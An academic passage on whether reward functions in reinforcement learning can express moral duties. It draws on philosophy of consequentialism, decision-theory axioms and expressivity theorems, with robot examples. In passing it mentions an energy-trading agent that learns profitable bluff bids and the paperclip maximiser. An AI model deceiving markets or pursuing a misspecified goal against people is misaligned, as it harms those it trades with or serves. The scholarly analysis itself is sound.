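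A duty not to kill doesn't depend on the delay. People who think that saving two can justify killing one wouldn't want a single step of delay to decide whether it does, either.

Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, points out that if I mustn't lie even to prevent many later lies of my own, a faithful restatement has to rank my lying now as many times worse than my lying later. He thinks a non-consequentialist may reasonably find this hard to believe. Discounting helps by giving later acts less weight, but the discount needed depends on the number of victims. The discount factor would have to be below 0.5 to stop the robot from killing one person in order to avoid killing two a step later. With five later victims it would have to be below 0.2, which would leave the robot hardly able to plan a delivery.

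A better repair is to penalize the robot when it acts instead of when somebody dies. The robot received a penalty of 2 when it left the valve open, pushing the bystander would add a penalty of 1 now, and refraining adds none. The robot therefore refrains, however long the delay. But it also has no reason to go back and close the valve when it could do so safely, since it has already been penalized for the two deaths. To give it a reason, the designer has to add a reward for preventing deaths that is small enough that no number of rescues adds up to the penalty for a killing. If there is no limit to the number of people at risk, no positive reward is small enough, and the designer has to give not killing strict priority over preventing deaths.

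### Theories that resist restatement

Brown argues that even with every concession to the consequentialisers, some theories don't fit. By his definition, a theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, the right options are the ones that rank highest. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions taken together:

- Two people who face the same options have the same right options.
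- Every choice includes at least one right option.
- If $x$ is right and $y$ is wrong in one choice, then $y$ is wrong in every choice that includes $x$.

A single ranking guarantees all three conditions. To prove the converse, Brown counts $y$ as at least as good as $x$ if $y$ is right in a choice between just those two. The second condition then makes any two worlds comparable. The third rules out cycles, because if $x$, $y$ and $z$ formed one, all three would be wrong in a choice containing all three, contrary to the second condition.

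Agent-relative duties violate the first condition. If I have to choose between a world in which you violate somebody's rights and a world in which I do, I should choose the first, and you should choose the second. Giving each person a separate ranking solves this, but Brown objects that there is then no single thing, "the good", that everyone ought to maximise. He also shows that many such sets of rankings fit the same verdicts, because the verdicts don't determine how a world from my position compares with a world from yours. This matters a great deal for whether consequentialism has any content, but very little for someone building a robot, who needs only one reward that works.

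Nathan Howard (2022), in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, thinks that a shared standard is possible after all. He starts from a case in which Hans, Franz and Jens must each decide whether to kill somebody to stop the other two from killing. To forbid Hans to kill, a shared ranking has to place killings by Jens and Franz above a killing by Hans alone. A killing by Hans alone ranks above killings by Hans and Franz, so killings by Jens and Franz also rank above killings by Hans and Franz. The same reasoning from Jens's position gives the opposite order, which is a contradiction.

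Howard distinguishes outcomes by how they appear to the person choosing. For Hans, "I kill" is a different outcome from "Hans kills", and only Hans can think of his killing as "I kill". Everyone can then agree that "I kill" is worse than "two others kill", which removes the contradiction. Programmers do something similar when they install the same line of code, "−1 if this robot kills", in every robot in a fleet.

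The second condition excludes moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. Dreier replies that theories with dilemmas are implausible anyway, and Brown agrees. The philosopher Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that every option loses to something. Rewards can't represent this ranking, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. An agent that must break one of two promises still receives −1 whichever it breaks, so the reward does partly record the wrong. But the learning algorithm compares only totals, so the less bad of two wrongs counts as the best action.

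The third condition excludes theories on which people need only do well enough. Suppose an option is permissible if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best one available. When the options produce 100, 80 and 60, the first two are permissible. When they produce 100, 80 and 120, the option worth 100 is still permissible but the one worth 80 is wrong. No single ranking can fit both choices, because it would have to put 80 level with 100 in the first and below it in the second.

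### Good deeds that nobody has to do

Optional good deeds also violate the third condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a person in moderate pain who has two painkillers and needs both because she has built up a tolerance. Two strangers in equal pain need only one each. Most people would say that she may keep the painkillers, even though giving them away would relieve twice as much pain. If the only rule were to pick the best outcome, she would have to give them away.

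Portmore's solution is to use two rankings. The first counts only the well-being of other people. The second counts everybody's, but gives the agent's own ten times the weight of anyone else's. An act is wrong only if some alternative beats it on both. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, the scores are as follows:

| Option | Others' well-being | Everyone's, with the agent's own × 10 |
|---|---|---|
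| Give the tablets away | 2 | 2 |
| Take both | 0 | 10 |
| Throw them in the river | 0 | 0 |

Giving them away is best on the first ranking and taking them is best on the second, so both are permissible. Throwing them away is wrong because it ranks below giving them away on both. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and Portmore has since worked on more sophisticated versions. Brown notes that the two-ranking view violates his third condition, so no single ranking can replace the pair.

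The construction with separate rewards for norms and praise uses its two scores in the opposite way to Portmore. Portmore permits an act unless an alternative beats it on both rankings. An "ethical" policy in the construction has to be the best on both rewards, which makes every available good deed compulsory. To see the difference in the Public Civility Game, one could rank its three policies once by norms plus praise and once by norms plus the agent's own goal. Using the bin scores 2.4 and 0.59, throwing the garbage aside without hitting anyone scores 0 and 2.27, and throwing it regardless scores −10 and −5.33. The embedding permits only using the bin. By Portmore's rule the first two policies are permissible and the third is wrong, which seems to be what the norm and the praise are meant to express.

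One reason to give people such options is that morality shouldn't take over their lives. I think a robot has no life to protect in this way, but its owner does. Dargasz describes a map on which somebody has fallen into the water and can't get out, but is in no danger of drowning. The robot could deliver its parcel on the way to this person by taking a slightly longer route. An agent trained with a calculated ethical weight takes the shortest route instead. When Dargasz placed the agent beside the delivery point, it walked around that point, because delivering the parcel would have ended the episode before the rescue. Dargasz thinks the longer route could well be morally permissible.

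One way to leave room for the owner's purposes is to treat duties as limits. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025), an agent maximises the utility of its mission subject to a constraint written in *deontic logic*, a formal language for obligations. The constraint prohibits whole classes of behaviour, and the agent chooses the most useful of the rest. Makarova and Abbas illustrate the method on sample MDPs. The duties still depend on a number, because the logic derives an agent's duty from maximising a value. They describe the result as maximising two value functions, one of which is implicit.

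### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Dreier thinks a restatement captures a theory if it gives the same verdict as the original in every case. He compares the two theories to temperatures of 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit, which differ only in notation. In his view, we have no idea of a good outcome that is independent of what we ought to choose, so calling an outcome "better" adds nothing to calling it the one to choose. Schroeder observes that Portmore can't accept this, because Portmore recommends the restated theory as more attractive than the original, which would be impossible if they were the same theory.

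Schroeder's own answer to Dreier is that goodness and constraints have different structures. Happiness comes in degrees, and one can trade some of it for more elsewhere. A constraint only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Most people who believe in a constraint against killing would lift it to avert a catastrophe, which suggests that it has a strength after all. But the philosopher Frances Kamm offers a way to keep it all-or-nothing by writing the limit into the duty itself, as in "do not kill to save fewer than fifty people".

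A reward of 1 for each life saved and a penalty of 49.5 for killing would reproduce Kamm's verdict in simple cases. But suppose that killing would save 49 people and also get a parcel delivered, with the delivery worth 1. The rewards then total 50, which exceeds the penalty. The delivery therefore makes the robot kill, although the parcel is irrelevant under Kamm's duty.

Even a theory that reaches the right verdict may explain it wrongly. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, held that if broken promises are bad, this is because breaking promises is wrong, so a theory that derives the wrongness from the badness reverses the explanation. More recently, Christopher Howard has argued that a consequentialist who refuses to kill for the Mafia has to explain her refusal by a self-indulgent wish to keep her hands clean, when the real reason is the value of the victim.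 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a consequentialist reply, that the victim's value may be exactly why the agent ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't kill.

This seems a fair defence of a person who can state her reasons, but a penalty of 1 doesn't include any reasons. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, who defend consequentialising for practical purposes, concede that their models "either misrepresent or make opaque" the justifications that a duty-based agent could give. This loss matters in practice when circumstances change. If the robot in the town square gets −1 for every contact, it is penalised even for helping a man who has slipped and asked for a hand, although the reason for the penalty no longer applies.

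### Goodness in one respect

Knoks and Slavkovik bring this debate to reinforcement learning by asking which moral words a reward could stand for. *Evaluative* words such as "good" and "bad" come in degrees, but *deontic* words such as "required" and "forbidden" don't. There is also a neutral state between good and bad, but not between right and wrong. Because rewards come in degrees, they conclude that a reward can't express a duty. It can express how good or bad an action is in some respect, or perhaps how strong a reason there is for or against it.

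This alone doesn't show that an agent trained on rewards can't follow duties. Boiling is all-or-nothing, yet it can be defined by a temperature, which comes in degrees. Similarly, Knoks and Slavkovik call an action right, relative to a reward function, if it is part of the optimal policy. But their argument does show that the duty appears only at the level of the whole policy. Other rewards can outweigh a penalty of 1 for breaking a promise, so whether the penalty works as a prohibition depends on everything else the agent could gain.

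Knoks and Slavkovik have a second objection to using a single reward. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you see a child drowning. You should save the child, but the promise still counts for something, which is why you owe your friend an apology. If the rescue is worth 100 and breaking the promise is worth −5, the single reward is 95, which doesn't show that there was a promise. They therefore prefer a list of rewards, here (100, −5), in which each reward can represent a different way an act is good or bad.

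They make the same complaint about a well-known experiment by Noothigattu and colleagues, who taught a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The reward behind its "constrained" policy mixed points for playing well with penalties for eating ghosts, and Knoks and Slavkovik find no basis in that mixture for calling any policy moral. A list would provide such a basis, though mainly for the benefit of the people who design or inspect the agent. If they combine the list into one reward before training, the agent learns from the combined number, 95.

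Lists also need a rule for combining their entries, and Knoks and Slavkovik criticise the fixed ranking of values that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use for their simulated car. The child's welfare matters more than the promise when the child is drowning, but the promise may matter more in other situations. If welfare always ranks first, you have to miss dinner to hand a tissue to a child with a runny nose, and if promises always rank first, you have to leave the drowning child in the water. Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that the agent's own goal belongs among the moral values, because ranking it above any of them trains the agent to put its own goal before a moral consideration.

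The example is a stronger objection to fixed rankings than to reward functions. If saving the child's life is worth 100, wiping a nose 0.1 and keeping the promise 5, a plain sum gives the right answer in both cases, because the size of each reward can vary with the state. The designer must foresee which circumstances matter, such as whether the promise was obtained by a lie, and include them in the state.

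### Agents that learn reasons

Dargasz's robot at the narrow bridge works out its obligations before it takes any rewards into account. Like the agent in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, it uses the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons, which is built from rules with exceptions. One rule leads from "there is a person on the bridge" to "don't push anyone off", and another leads from "there is a person in the water" to "rescue them". The robot starts with no rules and learns both the rules and their priority from the moral judge's objections. One neural network then carries out the delivery, another carries out the rescue, and a third blocks moves likely to push somebody off the bridge.

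Dargasz compared this agent with one trained by the ethical-weight method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, running 1,000 test episodes in each setting. On the first map, the reason-based agent made every delivery and carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes in which someone fell in, but it pushed people off the bridge 44 times, each time on its way to a rescue. The ethical-weight agent also made every delivery, carried out 874 rescues and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where a passer-by was going to fall in and went there to wait.

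Dargasz then trained both agents on other maps and changed something:

| Test | Reason-based agent | Reward-weighted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Map with a dangerous spot on the shore, as trained | 536 rescues in 537 episodes with a fall; 17 pushes | 877 in 877; no pushes |
| Dangerous spot moved, no retraining | 99 in 396; no pushes | 61 in 791; 7 pushes |
| Person blocking one bridge moved to the other, no retraining | 438 pushes; 1,000 deliveries | 195 pushes; 477 deliveries |

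Neither agent coped well with the changes. After the dangerous spot moved, the reason-based agent was easier to repair because it needed only a new rescue network, which took 7,000 episodes to train, while the other agent needed a new ethical weight and 30,000 episodes of training. After the bridges changed, two of the reason-based agent's networks needed retraining, and until then it pushed people off at about the same rate per delivery as the other agent. Its clearest advantage was on a larger map with three bridges, where it still made every delivery and carried out 568 rescues, while calculating the other agent's ethical weight exceeded a two-hour limit.

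Dargasz regards the reward-weighted agent's better scores on familiar maps as *overfitting*, meaning the agent had learned accidental features of the training map that wouldn't hold elsewhere. That explains why it waits at the spot where somebody always falls in, but is less convincing as an explanation of why it lets a pedestrian step off the bridge first, as a considerate person would if there were time.

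The reason-based agent can't take time into account, because its rules contain no probabilities. In one test, Dargasz repeatedly placed it in the conflict between the two duties, with an even chance that a collision would push the person off the bridge. When the person in the water had a 10 per cent chance of drowning at each step, the agent rescued 761 people and pushed 456 in. At 30 per cent, it rescued 413 and pushed 450 in, and its priorities stayed the same. Dargasz sees some merit in this, since a change from 10 to 11 per cent shouldn't reverse an agent's moral priorities, but she considers the neglect of consequences a serious limitation. Knoks and Slavkovik find the same fault in a fixed ranking of values, whereas this agent ranks reasons. More feedback could add finer rules, such as one for a swimmer visibly struggling.

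The modules themselves still learn from rewards. The moral judge's rules required the agent to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the rescue network got its reward when nobody was left in the water, so it went to the nearest person. The judge was also a program with fixed rules, so these experiments show that an agent can learn priorities that somebody has already written down. It is still unknown whether an agent could learn sensible priorities from people.

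### Virtue as a habit

Ghasemi and Crowley argue that rules are brittle in situations nobody foresaw and that a single reward hides the conflicts between values. They would rather give agents virtues, such as honesty, in the form of stable habits that persist when incentives or partners change. Their paper is a research plan without experiments. They suggest that agents could learn good habits by observing imperfect models, and they sketch a system that first blocks forbidden actions and then chooses between a virtuous policy and a utilitarian one.

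The most concrete evidence they cite comes from other researchers' work on *affinity-based* reinforcement learning. This method starts from a template policy $\pi_0$ that represents the virtue, for example by choosing the honest action most of the time. The agent then maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L$$

where $L$ is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the template's, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference matters. In a simple game modelled on *Papers, Please*, in which the player is a border inspector, agents chose the virtuous action more often as $\lambda$ increased. The game had only one agent, and the results were sensitive to the choice of $\lambda$ and $\pi_0$.

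The penalty here differs from an ordinary reward because it depends on how often the agent would take each action, not just on the action it takes. This makes it a better model of a habit. But Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether such methods reduce all ethical guidance to a single number again, and here $\lambda$ plays much the same role as an ethical weight. Suppose an inspector can either be honest and earn nothing or take a bribe of $g$, and the template is always honest. If the inspector takes the bribe with probability $q$, then $J = gq - \lambda q^2$, which is highest at $q = g/(2\lambda)$ if that is at most 1. With $\lambda = 5$, the inspector accepts a bribe of 1 10% of the time, a bribe of 4 40% of the time, and a bribe of 10 every time.

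## When one reward function can replace several

The border inspector would accept a large enough bribe because one number covers both honesty and the bribe. Many reinforcement-learning researchers see nothing wrong in principle with using one number. In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed what researchers now call the *reward hypothesis*, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If he is right, then whatever moral rewards a designer lists, and whatever sensible rule she uses to combine them, some single reward function would do the same job.

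### The dispute over a single number

A *scalar* reward is a single number, not a list. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) goes further than the reward hypothesis, arguing that maximising a scalar reward is enough to produce intelligence and all its abilities. A squirrel that only minimises its hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recall where it hid them, and social skill to mislead thieves. In a rich enough world, even a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected might produce an agent that understands tides, quarries stone and persuades people to help.

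That claim is about the abilities an agent acquires while pursuing a goal, whereas the reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can represent. But Silver and colleagues also state that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. They treat multi-objective learning as a special case and argue that solving the general problem will also solve its special cases.

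Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that methods for lists of rewards are more general than methods for scalars, because a scalar is a list with one entry. They added that weighted sums never select certain compromises, such as the fringe route through the town square, and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order. An agent that learns about each objective separately can also adapt almost at once when people change their priorities, while an agent that has seen only the total lacks the information to do so.

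They grant that an agent with one reward might develop separate drives. Evolution selects only for reproduction, yet it produced animals with distinct drives for food, water and company. But they think designing the separate objectives directly is more practical.

Vamplew and colleagues also consider scalar rewards dangerous. The pebble collector reminds them of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. A more ordinary example is an agent that trades a household's solar power and learns that bluff bids are profitable. This argument seems weaker than the others. The pebble collector is dangerous because its reward leaves people out, and separate rewards for pebbles and shells would leave them out too. Separate objectives do make it easier for the people who review the agent to see afterwards which trade-off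 led to a bad decision.

The argument from generality also needs a qualification. An agent has to end up with one policy, so anyone who uses a list of rewards also needs a rule that ranks policies by it. The two sides disagree about whether a single reward can always reproduce that ranking, which is a mathematical question.

### Four axioms and a fifth

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choice under uncertainty. Suppose somebody compares *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The theorem has four axioms:

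- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: A is at least as good as B exactly when a chance of A, and otherwise C, is at least as good as the same chance of B, and otherwise C.
- *Continuity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

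A decision maker's preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if she ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. But people who give one consideration absolute priority over all others reject the continuity axiom, and people who find justice and mercy incomparable reject completeness.

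Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, applied the theorem to an agent's histories, meaning everything it observes and does from the start. A utility function on histories is not yet a reward, but there is an easy way to get one. At each step, pay the agent the change in utility:

$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $t$ is the next observation and action, and $h\cdot t$ is $h$ followed by $t$. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. The four axioms are therefore enough for the reward hypothesis to hold, provided that the reward may depend on the full history so far.

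A Markovian reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*. Given the other four, it amounts to this. For every step $t$ there is a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all futures A and B,

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A) - u(B)\bigr)$$

Adding the same first step to two futures may shrink the difference between them, but can't reverse it. The five axioms hold if and only if there is a Markovian reward $r$ with $u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$. This is the usual discounted sum, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

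Ordinary moral judgments often violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot passes a woman in a corridor and can either stop to apologise (A) or drive on (B). Apologising is better if the robot has just bumped into her ($t$), but driving on is better if it hasn't. The left side of the equation is then positive and the bracket on the right is negative, so no $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 satisfies it.

The axiom's original form, which mentions only lotteries, shows the conflict clearly. When $\gamma(t)=1$, the axiom requires indifference between two coin tosses. The first leads either to a bump with an apology or to an uneventful drive. The second leads either to a bump without an apology or to an apology without a bump. Nobody who understands apologies would be indifferent. Gratitude, debts and promises raise the same problem, because each makes the value of an act depend on what came before it.

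### Treating two people alike

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, looked for tasks that no Markovian reward can express. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of *trajectories* (fixed-length sequences of states and actions). They considered only deterministic policies. They found inexpressible tasks of all three kinds, and a single example with two states and two actions contains one of each.

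In a natural moral reading of the example, two visitors arrive one after the other at a hospital ward after hours, and a robot decides whether to admit each one. The robot only has to treat them alike, so the acceptable policies are to admit both or to turn both away.

Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the rewards for admitting the first and second visitor, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the rewards for turning them away. The acceptable policies earn $a_1+a_2$ and $b_1+b_2$, and the unacceptable ones earn $a_1+b_2$ and $b_1+a_2$. Each pair sums to $a_1+a_2+b_1+b_2$, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both of the unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are best, all four policies tie. Discounting the second visitor's reward doesn't change the argument.

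A Markovian reward determines the best actions in each state separately. So if two best policies take different actions in several states, following one policy in some states and the other elsewhere is also best. Skalse and Abate prove that a set of policies is the exact set of best policies for some Markovian reward if and only if one can describe it by listing the good actions in each state and allowing every combination of them. Therefore, no Markovian reward makes tossing a coin between two patients the only best policy, since choosing either patient outright would be just as good.

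A designer could avoid the problem by picking one of the acceptable policies, such as admitting both visitors, and giving a reward of 1 for each admission. But this ranks admitting only one visitor above turning both away, so a partly trained robot may favour one visitor when it could have treated them equally by refusing both. The choice is also fragile, because if a 2-point penalty for the effect on the ward is later added to admitting the second visitor, the robot will admit only the first.

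Shuwa Miura proved in 2022 that several rewards, each with a minimum expected return, can pick out sets of policies that no single reward can. On the ward, the first reward could be 1 for admitting the first visitor and −1 for admitting the second, and the second reward could be the reverse. If the designer requires an expected return of at least 0 on both, the only deterministic policies that pass are the two acceptable ones. But a robot that tosses a separate coin for each visitor also passes, even though it treats them differently half the time.

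A milder failure concerns duties to do enough. Suppose a robot in a burning house passes two bedrooms and has to warn at least one of the sleepers, who will wake the other. A reward of 1 per warning ranks the three acceptable policies (totals 2, 1 and 1) above the unacceptable one (0). But Abel and colleagues show that no Markovian reward can make three such policies equally good and the fourth worse. If the second warning adds nothing after the first, it also adds nothing without the first, and the same holds with the warnings exchanged. The robot therefore has to treat the second warning as an improvement, much as a reward for praiseworthy acts makes optional good deeds compulsory.

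Another of their examples compares policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. A moral analogy is two border inspectors who are never offered a bribe, though one would refuse it and the other would accept it. Every Markovian reward gives them equal returns, although many people would think the first has the better character. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that goals concern only what happens. That assumption seems reasonable while both inspectors stay at their post, but less so if they might move to a busier border where someone could offer them a bribe.

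Inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random, 200 for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give a fast algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They tested it on a small grid with a goal and a fire, listing two very cautious policies as acceptable, and a standard learner given the resulting reward soon found one of them. But the algorithm needs the list of acceptable policies as input, so it helps only a designer who already knows which policies are morally acceptable.

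### Why only weighted sums work

Skalse and Abate consider a list of rewards and an arbitrary rule that ranks all policies, including stochastic ones, by their expected returns on those rewards. They prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce the whole ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards (a linear scalarisation) also reproduces it.

The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. If $m_\pi(s,a)$ is that frequency, the expected return of any Markovian reward is

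$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, m_\pi(s,a)$$

which is linear in the frequencies. Now suppose a single reward reproduces the ranking. Two policies with the same return on every objective tie under the designer's rule, so they must also tie under the single reward. Any change in the frequencies that leaves all the objectives' returns alone must then leave the single return alone. A linear function that changes only when certain other linear functions change is a weighted sum of them.

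The town square shows what this means for a lexicographic order. With people first, a weight of 3 put the four deterministic policies in the right order. But suppose the robot goes straight across on 51 days out of 100 and round the outside on the rest. Its average values are 6.08 for delivery and −4.08 for people. The fringe route has 5 and −4, so it should rank higher, if only by a hair. For a weighted sum to agree, we need

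$$5 - 4w > 6.08 - 4.08w, \quad\text{so}\quad w > 13.5$$

If the robot goes straight across on 501 days out of 1,000, the weight has to exceed 126. The two policies' scores on people can be arbitrarily close while their delivery scores still differ by more than 1, so no weight ranks every such pair correctly. The exceptions are trivial cases where the lower-ranked rewards are constant, or rank the policies in the same order as the first reward or in exactly the reverse order.

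A worst-case rule ranks each policy by its lowest return on any objective. Suppose a nurse robot has one free hour and two lonely patients, and earns a separate reward for keeping each patient company. Always visiting the first patient gives (1, 0), always visiting the second gives (0, 1), and tossing a coin gives (0.5, 0.5) on average. The worst-case rule ranks the coin toss first. In any weighted sum, the coin toss scores halfway between the other two, so it can't beat both. A single reward can replace this rule only if one objective is always the lowest.

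A rule with a threshold can also be impossible to capture with a single reward, because the ranking of two policies can reverse when each is mixed with a third. Under the rule "be as quick as you can while jostling no more than five people on average", the fringe route (5, −4) ranks above the straight route (10, −8), which breaks the limit. If the robot instead goes round the outside on half of its days and takes one of these routes on the other half, the averages become (3.5, −2) with the fringe route and (6, −4) with the straight route. Both are within the limit, so the mix with the straight route ranks higher because it is quicker. Under a weighted sum, mixing two policies equally with a third always preserves their order. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that constrained objectives violate independence, and they show that such objectives can violate continuity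 too. Skalse and Abate also show that no single reward can capture a rule that counts how many thresholds a policy meets, unless every policy meets the same ones.

Their theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi considered a group in which each member, and the group as a whole, has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. He showed that if the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Replacing members with objectives and the group with a single reward gives the result about policies. The new theorem needed its own proof because Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and every possible lottery over them, whereas an agent may have infinitely many trajectories and can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

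People usually read Harsanyi's theorem as an argument for adding up utilities, since anyone who accepts the axioms has to do so. Skalse and Abate present their theorem as a limitation of rewards. The mathematics supports both readings, and which one to prefer depends on whether one finds the axioms or the excluded rankings more convincing. In the threshold example, a defender of single rewards can fairly object that diluting two options equally shouldn't reverse their order. A critic who objects to Harsanyi on fairness grounds will reply that it matters how benefits are spread among people, as with the two lonely patients. An objection to rewards therefore has to show that no reward expresses a certain ranking and also argue that the ranking is a good one.

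### Leaving a person able to refuse

Some moral requirements concern what could happen as well as what does. For example, a person who goes along with something has consented only if she could have refused. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. A modal reward may depend on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action.

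Suppose a robot pushes a resident's wheelchair to the garden every morning, either through the hall, which is quicker, or through the kitchen. Each room has a button meant to stop the chair. In one house both buttons work, but in another the hall button does nothing. The resident loves the garden and never presses either button. The hall is the better route in the first house, but the kitchen is better in the second, because she couldn't stop the chair in the hall if she wanted to refuse.

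If the state includes the chair's position and whether she has pressed a button, but not the wiring, each route produces the same states and actions in both houses. Under any Markovian reward, a route therefore has the same return in both houses, so no such reward can rank the hall higher in one house and the kitchen higher in the other.

In the second house alone, a penalty for entering the hall would be enough. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can match a modal task in any single environment, but that no ordinary reward matches it in all environments unless the task was never really modal. They don't think the single-environment result helps much, because the designer would have to work out every state in which the relevant possibility is missing. Abel and colleagues found similarly that the non-modal tasks they studied may have a suitable reward in each of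 several environments but no single reward that suits them all.

Adding the wiring to the state would turn the possibility into a present fact, but the robot would then need some way to detect it, and a button that nobody presses provides no evidence of how it is wired. Skalse and Abate sketch, but haven't tested, a more general method in which the agent also learns how well it could perform certain side tasks, such as returning to its starting point, and its reward depends on those estimates. The side tasks are also limited to things the agent itself could do. Skalse and Abate note that the method arguably excludes an instruction to remain able to receive feedback, because feedback involves a second agent. The resident's ability to refuse seems to be excluded for the same reason.

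### What a large enough weight achieves

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues proved in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2022) that, for one moral value, a large enough ethical weight lets a weighted sum put ethics first. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues later extended the result to several values. This may seem to contradict the fact that no weighted sum reproduces a lexicographic order.

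The guarantee covers only the best policy in one known environment, while the impossibility result concerns the ranking of all policies. In the square, with any weight above 1, the best policy is to go round the outside, even when the robot may mix routes at random, but no weight also ranks all the inferior mixtures correctly.

Even if only the best policy matters, the weight needed depends on the environment. In the Public Civility Game, the threshold was the ratio of gain to ethical loss, 0.84/0.12, or 7. If the same gain came with an ethical loss of one millionth, the threshold would be 840,000. Ethical losses in other environments can be arbitrarily small, so a designer cannot choose a weight in advance that is safe in every environment.

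When the designer knows how much is at stake for the agent's own goal, a good defense of the method is that mistakes about tiny ethical differences do little harm. Delivery values in the square differ by at most 8, so a weight of $w$ can put two policies in the wrong order only if the average numbers of people they jostle differ by no more than $8/w$. At a weight of 800, that is a hundredth of a person per trip. But the designer of a robot for unfamiliar places doesn't know the maximum difference in delivery values and so can't calculate this bound. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues also found that very large weights can stop agents from learning their task. Skalse and Abate leave open how much one can lose, in general, by approximating a multi-objective task with a single reward.

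### Putting the past into the state

Many of the failures disappear if the state includes a record of the past. On the ward, the state at the second visitor's arrival can include what happened to the first, with a reward of −1 for treating the second differently. Admitting both and turning both away then earn 0, and the other two policies earn −1. Bowling and colleagues report that a follow-up paper by Abel and others resolved the two-state example by constructing new states in this way. The corridor robot's state likewise only has to record whether the robot has just bumped into somebody.

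The same repair works for attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markovian reward has a return equal to, for example, the logarithm of another reward's return on every conceivable trajectory. Whether a cautious agent gambles may depend on how much it has already gained, but a Markovian reward on the original states ignores past gains. This result doesn't refute Silver and colleagues' claim that scalar rewards can represent risk-averse utilities, because their claim isn't limited to Markovian rewards. They allow the environment, which emits the reward, to depend on the whole history.

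A record of the past helps only with the fifth axiom. A limit on the average number of people jostled still violates independence, and a strict priority still violates continuity, because both axioms concern how to compare lotteries over complete histories. A record also doesn't help with the wheelchair, since complete records of the mornings in the two houses would be identical.

When a record does help, the number of possible records can be very large. After 20 visitors, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible sequences of admissions and refusals, and a learner will meet most of them rarely or never. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason to doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning. A designer who knows which parts of the history matter can use far fewer records. If fairness means treating everybody like the first visitor, three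 are enough: nobody has come yet, the first visitor got in, or the first visitor didn't.

That saving depends on a moral judgement. Suppose the first visitor was selling insurance and the second is a man whose father is dying. Treating them alike would be unfair, but the three records don't include their reasons for coming. The designer could add those reasons, then whether the patient wants to see the visitor, then whether the ward turned away somebody in the same position last week. She has to decide which parts of the past matter morally before the robot starts to learn, and a reward function was supposed to spare her some of that work.

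She might let a learning algorithm build its own summary of the past. The algorithm can discover which past events predict the reward, but somebody still has to give rewards that depend on the right events. A supervisor who remembers the earlier visitors could do this case by case without writing down a rule, and Bowling and colleagues allow for rewards based on observations that the agent doesn't share. The robot would still need enough memory to learn from these rewards, because without a record of the first visitor it can't learn when admitting the second will bring a penalty.

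## Considerations that outrank all others

If a designer believes that no saving of time can justify a death, her ranking violates the continuity axiom, no matter what information about the past the state includes. She could drop that axiom and have the agent maximise an ordered list of numbers instead of the single number that depends on the axiom.

### Giving up continuity

Suppose a delivery robot's trip can end in three ways: it arrives on time without hurting anyone, it arrives a minute late without hurting anyone, or it kills a pedestrian. Continuity requires that there be some risk of death, perhaps a tiny one, at which the designer is indifferent between the robot certainly arriving a minute late and a gamble in which it either arrives on time or kills a pedestrian.

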